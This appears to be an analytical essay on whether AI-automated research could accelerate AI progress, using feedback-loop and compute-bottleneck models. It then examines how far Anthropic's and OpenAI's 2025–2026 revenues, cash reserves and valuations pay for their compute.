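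*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that AI research could speed up on the compute labs already have. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among its authors. They estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. If AI matched expert researchers and took no more compute to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. That would use all of the chips that now serve customers, but 1 per cent of those chips could still run the equivalent of 200,000 researchers.

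Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because they duplicate each other's work and use up the easy ideas. Economists summarise this with the returns to research, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when the returns exceed one. Central estimates from historical data on three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. Using averages from these data, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

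That calculation assumes full automation and no shortage of compute or data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it may also overstate the returns, because labs' compute was growing quickly when the historical improvements happened. Some of the apparent software gains may have depended on the additional chips.

### The feedback loops inside a lab

Cunningham and colleagues have a model that doesn't require full automation. It defines algorithmic efficiency, $A$, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so $A$ doubles when a lab can reach the same capability with half the compute. The model describes how $\dot{A}$, the rate at which researchers improve algorithms, changes as $A$ grows while staff and chips stay the same.

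In the self-feedback loop, existing algorithms affect the search for new ones. Past discoveries can make the next one easier by providing better tools, or harder because the simple ideas have already been found. The strength of the loop is measured as an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of algorithmic progress ($\dot{A}$) caused by a 1 per cent change in the level of algorithms ($A$).

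The critical value for the strength of the self-feedback loop is one. If the improvement made each month doubles when $A$ doubles, the lab keeps improving at the same percentage rate. If the monthly improvement less than doubles, percentage growth slows, and if it more than doubles, percentage growth speeds up. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the loop's strength is well below one, so these industries have needed more and more research to keep growing steadily.

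AI adds a loop in which better models and better algorithms improve each other. Cunningham and colleagues call it the core feedback loop. Its strength is the product of the elasticities of its steps. If a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.5 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent gain in model capability makes algorithms improve 1 per cent faster, the loop has a strength of 0.5.

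With $C$ for capabilities, the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the self-feedback loop and the second is the core loop. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the condition. Progress could still slow at a lab that had automated all of its research if new ideas became hard enough to find. The elasticities can also change, so an acceleration that sustains itself today may stop later.

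### The loop that runs through money

The model's economic loop resembles the funding link. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more compute and data, and these make AI more capable still. Output can mean a country's GDP or a single lab's revenue.

As an invented example, suppose that a lab's self-feedback loop has a strength of 0.4 and its core loop 0.5, for a total of 0.9. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the monthly improvement rises by a factor of only about 1.87. Unless staff or compute grow, each doubling therefore takes about 7 per cent longer than the last. If the first takes six months, the tenth takes about eleven.

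If the lab rents more chips for experiments as its revenue grows, that adds an economic loop of 0.2 and brings the total to 1.1. Each doubling then takes about 7 per cent less time than the last, and the tenth takes just over three months.

| Loops inside the lab (illustrative) | Total with an economic loop of 0.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Progress slows with or without the revenue |
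| 0.9 | 1.1 | Progress accelerates only with the revenue |
| 1.1 | 1.3 | Progress accelerates either way, but faster with the revenue |

With an economic loop of this size, whether progress accelerates depends on revenue only when the internal loops add up to between 0.8 and 1. Above 1, progress can accelerate on the lab's existing chips. Below 0.8, even successful products can't start a self-sustaining acceleration, though they can still pay for steady progress.

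Simple addition works if the revenue pays for experiments or for running AI researchers. The full condition also covers revenue spent on training compute and data:

$$\frac{c}{1-s} + t + \frac{d}{1-s} > 1$$

Here $s$ is the self-feedback loop, $c$ the core loop, $t$ the economic loop through training compute and data, and $d$ the economic loop through experiments and AI researchers. With the same invented numbers, spending the revenue on experiments gives $(0.5 + 0.2)/0.6$, or about 1.17. Spending it on training compute gives $0.5/0.6 + 0.2$, or about 1.03, which only just meets the condition. The formula assumes that a 1 per cent rise in output raises investment in compute and data by 1 per cent.

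The economic loop between AI progress and lab funding can be strong without wide adoption of AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that output can also stand for a lab's whole budget, most of which investors currently finance based on their expectations. If investors offer more money when a lab builds a better model, the loop works before new customers sign up. Even with the money, though, labs may be unable to get the compute. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

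Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and three economists applied the same reasoning to the whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In a simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation of other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. A singularity here means that growth becomes infinite in the model.

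Forethought has also roughly estimated the chance that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself once AI has automated research. It gives about 50 per cent for the software loop, 65 per cent for better chip designs and technology, and 80 per cent for making more chips. Making more chips is also the loop that most needs somebody to finance factories.

### How close the loops are to the threshold

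Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of whether the internal loops are already strong enough. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and rewrite the condition as a product of three terms:

$$\frac{\text{growth of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth of research effort}} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

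Research effort, $R$, combines human researchers, experiments and AI researchers. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the first term is one. They estimate the last term at about 6.5 from the relation between training compute and index scores. The middle term must therefore exceed about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

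They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive.

The 9 per cent figure is probably too high. The fourfold gain behind it is the median answer in a poll of 130 employees, and Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, even though Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the company's code. The employees were also describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, typical reported gains were 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. And a faster engineer doesn't speed up research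 by the same amount if experiments take as long as before.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would have averaged 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing.

The threshold is no more certain. It is based on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but a 2026 estimate that covers the whole training process is tenfold a year. If the tenfold figure were used and the other numbers stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

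So the calculation is weak evidence that labs have not yet reached a self-sustaining acceleration, and even weaker evidence about whether they will next year. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A newer estimate by a different method is almost exactly at the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes between the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does per chip. Both have to improve quickly. If AI does more work per chip but can't do new tasks, research has to wait for humans to do the remaining tasks. If it can do more tasks but does no more work per chip, the lab has to spread the same chips over more work.

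Tadepalli estimates that the work done per chip has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of frontier labs about 2.4-fold. The returns to efficiency are the ratio of the logarithms of those growth rates, which is 1.07. The returns to capability are 3.45. Progress accelerates if both exceed one, so efficiency is the likely limit because its returns are only just above one.

When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, AI progress accelerated in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The labs could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing their own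 figures.

Tadepalli's model covers only the chips that run automated researchers. It leaves out the chips those researchers need for experiments and training, so it can't show whether a shortage of those chips would stop the acceleration.

### Faster research without better products

Even if AI research did speed up, a lab might not have much more to sell. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research requires only the narrow ones. An AI system could become excellent at speeding up training code, where a computer can check the result in minutes, but remain mediocre at work that is hard to check.

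In that case, algorithmic efficiency would improve faster, but revenue might not grow faster. The lab could train models of today's quality more cheaply, but it would still need investors or its existing products to pay for new chips. A broad acceleration would give the lab much better products, although customers might take years to adopt them.

Progress can also stall if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that training a model has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary progress a growth spurt, and they think such spurts are likely.

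A test with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible, shows how AI agents could speed up research on existing compute. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. AI agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their gains then shrank and had roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Agents with better judgement might keep improving for longer, but at the level of skill tested, a lab couldn't get steady progress just by extending the runs.

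### Whether experiments need ever more compute

A lab with millions of AI researchers would still need to test their ideas. Its research could speed up on the chips it already has if good ideas can replace experiments, but if every idea needs a large trial run, most of the new researchers would be waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether compute can substitute for researchers by looking at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek divided their resources between the two from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. Labs should have responded by using far more compute per employee if the two are good substitutes, but should have changed that ratio little if they need both in fixed proportions.

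The elasticity of substitution measures how much compute per employee rises when pay rises relative to the price of compute. A value of 2 means that a 1 per cent rise in relative pay raises compute per employee by 2 per cent. If the elasticity is above 1, extra AI researchers can make up for a lack of chips, but if it is below 1, the stock of chips eventually limits research, however many AI researchers the lab runs.

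Whitfill and Wu's main estimate was 2.58, which favours acceleration. They also made a second estimate, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that a lab could afford. Frontier models had grown so fast that these experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even as compute became cheaper. The second estimate was about zero, which would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

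The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-size experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also fits poorly with Epoch AI's later estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it drops to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently.

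An elasticity below one would not rule out a large burst of progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, which points to American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research had the same elasticity and gave equal weight to compute and labour, unlimited AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could raise research effort at most fivefold. Progress could not then keep accelerating, but a fivefold boost might still put one lab far ahead of its rivals.

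The history of language models suggests that compute has mattered most at the frontier. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while algorithmic advances shared across the industry made it only 7.5 times as effective. The gains were much larger for weaker models, with the compute needed to reach a modest level of capability falling by up to 8,000-fold. So better algorithms have done more to reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities than to create new ones. The study covers only models that don't reason step by step before answering, so it leaves out a major recent source of progress.

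Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If both are 100, capability is 10,000, and raising algorithmic efficiency to 1,000 doesn't increase it until the lab gets more compute.

Labs may have found such algorithms only because they expected more chips. A lab with a fixed supply would have good reason to look for methods that work in small training runs, and its AI researchers could test those with less compute. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, but nobody knows how far such predictions will extend.

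### What slower compute growth would cost

If research does need ever more compute, a lab that can't pay for it could fall years behind schedule. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay using time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

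In their model, time horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and better algorithms come only from more experiments. Between 2019 and 2025, both time horizons and research compute grew at roughly constant rates. It follows that future growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute:

$$\text{future horizon growth} = \text{past horizon growth} \times \frac{\text{future compute growth}}{\text{past compute growth}}$$

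If compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. Accounting for the contribution of human researchers changes this slowdown only slightly, from 50 per cent to about 45 per cent.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model against Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of openly available AI models. Within each family, the models use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with compute over about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off somewhat at the top of that range. If that levelling off is real, a slowdown in compute would do more harm than the main forecast suggests.

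That forecast is based on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the earlier trend continued. An 80 per cent success rate would come seven years later than on that trend.

These delays show how much a shortage of money could matter if progress doesn't accelerate on existing chips. The model assumes this from the start, so the delays can't be evidence for it. Recent data give some reason to doubt the assumption. Tadepalli reports that time horizons doubled every 131 days from 2023, compared with every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole. The model could explain this only if compute growth had also sped up by about half.

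Tadepalli also uses an estimate that software accounts for 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons and compute for the rest. If software kept improving at the same rate on a fixed stock of chips, time horizons would double about every nine months instead of every four. But labs made those improvements while their supply of chips for experiments was growing, so without new chips software would probably improve more slowly unless AI researchers made up the difference.

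## How much of the compute bill customers pay today

If research can't speed up enough on the chips a lab already has, someone must keep paying for more chips. Anthropic's customers now cover nearly all of the company's spending. OpenAI's customers cover less than half of its spending, and outside funders cover the rest.

### Anthropic's revenue and compute

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the first half of 2025, it took in $1.2 billion and spent $2.3 billion. Customer payments therefore rose from about half of the compute bill to almost twice the bill.

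Anthropic tracks this as revenue per dollar of compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives 67 or 69 cents for the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 for the second quarter of 2026. Most of the other quarters can be calculated by subtraction, using nine-month totals in *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
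|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.50 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.68 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $3 billion | about $0.70 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

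A lab needs well over a dollar of revenue per dollar of compute to break even, because it also has to pay staff and other bills. Anthropic had $1.40 of revenue per dollar of compute in the first quarter of 2026 and still made an operating loss of about $1.7 billion. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation for the third-quarter loss from its amended prospectus. Short-term deals supplied about half of the quarter's compute and cost "significantly more" than long contracts. If the premium was around 50 per cent, it would explain the whole fall from $2.08 to $1.72. Anthropic also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity, without which it would have made an operating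 profit of about $1.4 billion.

There are also early signs of the price competition that Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur predict in *Up the Stack*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. That is less than 4 per cent of sales, so price cuts matter much less than the cost of chips. Revenue grew 47 per cent in the quarter, while the compute bill grew 78 per cent. Revenue growth may have slowed again since. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue rose about 23 per cent, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October.

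### The $80.7 billion loss and the cash in the bank

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but its operating loss was only $693 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of the net loss to an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares that are also worth $1 billion. If the company's value rises fivefold, those shares are worth $5 billion. The company now owes the investor something worth $4 billion more than before, so its accounts show a $4 billion loss, even though no cash has left the company. The other shareholders bear the cost because they will own a smaller part of the company.

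Tully reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of the year, and that it spent just $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets. Sacra puts operating cash flow for the first nine months at $6.6 billion. Together, these figures imply about $2.7 billion for the third quarter, even though Anthropic made an operating loss.

Reports of how much cash Anthropic holds differ mainly because they refer to different dates. Tully's figure of $122 billion comes from a filing with accounts to 30 June. Mowshowitz's figure of $131 billion matches Sacra's figures for 30 September, which are $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. A third figure, $146.6 billion, includes money that Anthropic could have borrowed but hadn't.

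The share sale in November added $91.6 billion from the public offering, including the extra shares that banks had the option to buy, and $26 billion from a private sale to chip and cloud companies (Anthropic, 2026). That brings the total to about $250 billion, before subtracting fees and any spending since September.

Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion of it, so it had used only about $10 billion of outside money since its founding.

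### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI has published no prospectus, so its figures come from press reports of investor calls and internal documents. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reports that the company took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, including about $19 billion on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing. That leaves about $9 billion for everything else, including running models for users.

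Revenue therefore fell slightly short of the roughly $15 billion that OpenAI spent on things other than research. In effect, investors paid for all of its research in 2025 and a small part of its other spending.

The gap has grown since. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 per cent more than it had forecast, on revenue of $35 billion. In 2027 it expects to burn another $40 billion while revenue triples to about $105 billion.

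Adding OpenAI's revenue and cash burn gives total spending of about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. On that rough measure, customers paid for 38 per cent of its spending in 2025, are paying for 44 per cent in 2026 and would pay for 72 per cent in 2027. OpenAI's plan therefore relies on customers to pay most of the bill within a year. The 2027 figure is a forecast, and the company has just missed its 2026 forecast by a wide margin.

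OpenAI and Anthropic can be compared directly for the third quarter of 2026. The OpenAI figures come from both of Dina's reports, including *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from second quarter | 47 per cent | almost 50 per cent |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | $0.6 billion | about $13.5 billion |
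| Adjusted operating margin | 15 per cent | −109 per cent |
| Share of operating costs that revenue covered | 97 per cent | about 43 per cent |

Dina notes that the revenue figures aren't quite comparable. Anthropic counts everything that cloud partners sell on its behalf, whereas OpenAI leaves out the partner's cut of some sales. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, so its revenue lead would shrink if both companies used OpenAI's method. The difference in losses should hardly change, though, because removing the partners' cut would lower Anthropic's revenue and costs by the same amount.

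OpenAI's adjusted margin improved during the quarter, from −150 per cent in the second quarter, as revenue grew faster than costs. Its adjusted loss still rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion because the business had become larger.

### What customers leave for research

The compute bill covers both research and serving customers, so revenue per dollar of compute doesn't show how much customers contribute to research. That depends on how each lab divides its chips between the two.

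Anthropic estimates that serving customers accounted for less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026, or at most about $3 billion. The margin on customers ($R - I$) was therefore at least $13.3 billion. If serving took exactly a third, research and other internal compute ($X$) cost about $6 billion. Subtracting that and the $8 billion spent on staff and everything else ($S$) from the margin gives the operating loss of $0.7 billion.

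So customers paid for all of the research compute and most of the payroll. If serving took much less than a third, research took more, but the margin would still have been nearly twice the cost of research compute.

These figures also make one projection in *AI 2027* look less far-fetched. Dean projected that the fictional OpenBrain would earn $7 in 2027 for each dollar of compute used to serve customers. Anthropic already earned more than $5 per dollar in the first half of 2026, although its way of counting partner sales inflates that number. A lab can evidently earn this much while strong rivals sell similar models, at least when chips are scarce.

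Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research in 2025. Yet OpenAI needed outside money for all of that research. One likely reason is that it serves many people who pay little or nothing, which spreads AI widely but uses chips without bringing in much money for research. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to Sacra, and OpenAI has begun testing advertisements on its free tier.

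### How long Anthropic could last without customers

One way to measure how far Anthropic's research depends on its customers is to ask how long it could continue if they all left tomorrow and nobody offered new funding.

At the end of June it had $122 billion and was spending about $18 billion a year on compute, so the money would have lasted nearly seven years. If spending had instead tripled every year, the money would have lasted about two. With $M$ in the bank, spending that starts at $s$ a year and growth by a factor of $g$ each year, the money lasts for

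$$T = \frac{\ln\left(1 + \frac{M \ln g}{s}\right)}{\ln g}$$

years. If spending doesn't grow, $T$ is just $M/s$.

Both the cash and the compute bill have since doubled. Anthropic now has about $250 billion in cash, and its third-quarter compute bill works out to $39.5 billion a year, so the cash would cover the bill for about as long as before.

A lab without customers would no longer need the chips that serve them. If those are still a third of the total, its compute bill falls to about $26 billion a year. But it would still have to pay its staff and other costs. Anthropic's adjusted margin implies that these run at about $18 billion a year, not counting pay in shares, which brings the total back up to $44 billion. (Some of that is the cost of selling, which would also fall.)

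| Cash and starting level of spending | No growth | Tripling each year | Fourfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: $122 billion, all compute at $18 billion a year | 6.8 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Now: $250 billion, all compute at $39.5 billion | 6.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.6 years |
| Now: research compute only, at $26 billion | 9.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.9 years |
| Now: research compute, staff and other costs, at $44 billion | 5.7 years | 1.8 years | 1.6 years |

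Growth matters far more than anything else in the table. At Anthropic's recent pace of about fourfold a year, it has less than two years even under the most favourable assumptions.

Anthropic can't really keep to the six-year case, because it has already signed contracts for more compute. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September and about $447.5 billion before 2031. If the payments after the first year are spread evenly, the contracts alone would use up $250 billion in about two and a half years. Anthropic could get out of some of them, but it can't cancel most of the largest.

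The contracts make less difference in the cases with fast growth, because a compute bill that tripled over the next year would come to about $72 billion, close to what Anthropic has already promised to pay. If Anthropic lost customers, the contracts would remove most of the saving, since it would still have to pay for the idle chips. It could use those chips for research, which would give its researchers about 50% more compute.

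The calculation is too pessimistic about Anthropic in one way, because it assumes spending would keep growing fourfold a year with no revenue. A real company would slow that growth to make its money last. Research would probably slow too, which is the weak version of the link between funding and AI progress.

If outside money only has to last until AI research speeds up, as some people think, two years could be enough. As Rijo notes, Anthropic told investors in November that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A large acceleration could arrive well before the money ran out, but two years could easily be too short if the acceleration is modest or makes research use even more chips.

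OpenAI has less financial slack. The $122 billion it raised earlier in 2026 would last about 2.7 years at this year's rate of cash burn. Without customers, the money would cover only about a year and a half of its total spending of $80 billion a year, before any savings on inference.

### The funding link at the two labs

OpenAI is the best evidence against the strong claim that AI progress depends on product revenue. Outside funders cover more than half of its costs, tens of billions of dollars a year, and its models have remained competitive. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's third-quarter recovery partly to new models, at a time when Anthropic's growth was slowing. A lab losing this much money can keep up with labs funded by their customers, at least for a few years.

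But OpenAI's revenue has almost tripled in a year, and its funders may be paying because of that. Its experience shows that sales don't have to cover the cost of research now, but it is little evidence of what funders would do if sales stopped growing.

Anthropic looks like the opposite case, but in the first half of 2025 its revenue covered only half of its compute costs. Investors therefore paid for research that probably helped produce the models customers bought in 2026. Slow sales in 2025 would not have stopped that research if investors had stayed patient.

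Anthropic also plans to spend more than its current revenue. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, argues that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has agreed to spend on compute. At the third quarter's pace, its revenue is about $68 billion a year. If demand for its products is close to saturation, which Williams considers possible, Anthropic could soon depend on investors again.

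The labs' recent fundraising somewhat supports the idea that outside money follows sales. Anthropic raised almost $118 billion in November, while OpenAI was still trying to close a $20 billion round in December and had given investors more time. But OpenAI had closed a $122 billion round earlier the same year, after a year in which it spent more than two and a half times its revenue. Investors accepted large losses then and may do so again.

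OpenAI will have a larger shortfall to cover if its sales disappoint. If revenue only doubles in 2027, to $70 billion, and the company still spends the planned $145 billion, its cash shortfall would be $75 billion instead of $40 billion, less whatever it saved by serving fewer customers.

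## What investors are buying when they fund an AI lab

An AI lab doesn't have to repay the money it raises by selling shares. If OpenAI's sales disappoint, its shareholders can only sell their shares to someone else. A lab can therefore operate without relying on customers until the money runs out. To raise more, it has to persuade investors that its future profits will be large enough to justify investing.

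### Working backwards from a share price

In standard finance theory, a company is worth the profits its owners expect from it, with later profits counting for less. An investor who could earn 12 per cent a year elsewhere, at similar risk, treats $112 next year as worth $100 today. If $r$ is this required return and $E[P_t]$ is the expected profit in year $t$, the value of the company is

$$V = \sum_{t} \frac{E[P_t]}{(1+r)^t}$$

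(Strictly, the sum should use the cash that owners can take out of the business, which can differ from profit.)

Nobody can forecast a lab's profits year by year, but the calculation also works backwards from the price. Suppose that the company pays no dividends, and that the investor sells after $n$ years at $k$ times that year's profit. If the company keeps a fraction $m$ of its revenue as profit, the revenue it needs by then is

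$$\text{revenue} = \frac{V(1+r)^n}{k\,m}$$

Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to CBS News. An investor who bought at $2 trillion would earn 12 per cent a year over ten years only if the company were worth $6.2 trillion at the end. If it were then valued at 25 times its annual profit, it would have to earn about $250 billion a year. At a 30 per cent profit margin, that would require annual revenue of about $830 billion.

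That is about twelve times Anthropic's annualised sales in the third quarter of 2026. The company would reach it by growing 28 per cent a year, and it recently grew by more than that in a single quarter. The margin is harder to reach, because Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was only 15 per cent, before deducting tax and share-based pay.

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

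| Change from the example | Yearly profit needed | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250 billion | $830 billion |
| Required return of 8 per cent | $170 billion | $580 billion |
| Required return of 20 per cent | $500 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| Fifteen years instead of ten | $440 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Sale at 15 times profit | $410 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| Profit margin of 43 per cent | $250 billion | $580 billion |
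| Profit margin of 15 per cent | $250 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| Profit margin of 3 per cent | $250 billion | $8.3 trillion |
| Starting price of $1.4 trillion | $170 billion | $580 billion |

The two extreme margins come from *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, in which the blogger thomaaaskirk thinks Anthropic's margin might end up closer to Walmart's (3 per cent) than to Microsoft's (43 per cent). One reason is that rivals can cheaply train their own models on a leading model's answers. If that pushes prices down to the cost of computing, a $2 trillion valuation would make sense only if customers spent the equivalent of about 6 or 7 per cent of current world output on Anthropic's models.

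Even the $830 billion a year in the main example implies very wide adoption. About 350 million people, roughly one in ten of the world's workers, would have to pay $200 a month. If the money came from large firms, Anthropic would need 83,000 of them paying an average of $10 million a year. Tully reports that Anthropic has 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's more recent value of $1.4 trillion and OpenAI's asking price of $1.25 trillion together imply about $1.1 trillion of yearly revenue.

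A lab can pay for its research even if its profits never justify its share price. Anthropic has raised about $259 billion from outsiders. For that sum to earn 12 per cent a year over the next ten years, the company would need about $32 billion of yearly profit. At a 30 per cent margin, that would take $107 billion of revenue, only about 1.6 times its recent sales. Investors who bought shares at a $2 trillion valuation could lose most of their money even if the company earned enough to repay everything outsiders had put into it.

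A lower share price would mainly mean that existing owners give up more of the company in the next round. If the company sells $100 billion of new shares, they give up about 7 per cent of it at a value of $1.5 trillion, but a third at $300 billion. Owners who believed they were close to a breakthrough might accept that. But they couldn't accept it many times, and compute bills that grow fourfold a year would soon require much larger sums. On the same assumptions, raising another $1 trillion would require about $410 billion more in yearly revenue.

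### The funding rounds of 2025 and 2026

So far investors have supplied rapidly growing amounts at rapidly growing prices.

| Date | Lab | Money for the lab | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | about $11 billion of a planned $20 billion | $1.25 trillion |
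| November 2026 | Anthropic (share listing) | about $118 billion | $1.5 trillion |

Anthropic's valuation rose more than fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026, overtaking OpenAI's. The 2025 figures come from Goldman Sachs' *Anthropic Raises $13B Series F at $183B Post-money Valuation* (2025), and OpenAI's March figure comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Demand for Anthropic's listing was strong. The company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold 980 million at $83 instead (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The shares closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), even though American share indexes hit seven-month lows. By early December the company's value had fallen to about $1.4 trillion, less than at the listing.

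OpenAI had a harder time raising money in the autumn. It first asked investors for $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. In late October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and people close to the deal described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a share listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). A week later OpenAI cut the amount to about $20 billion. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were likely to be the largest backers, alongside American venture capital firms such as Coatue and Sequoia. OpenAI had secured $11 billion by 7 November, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026).

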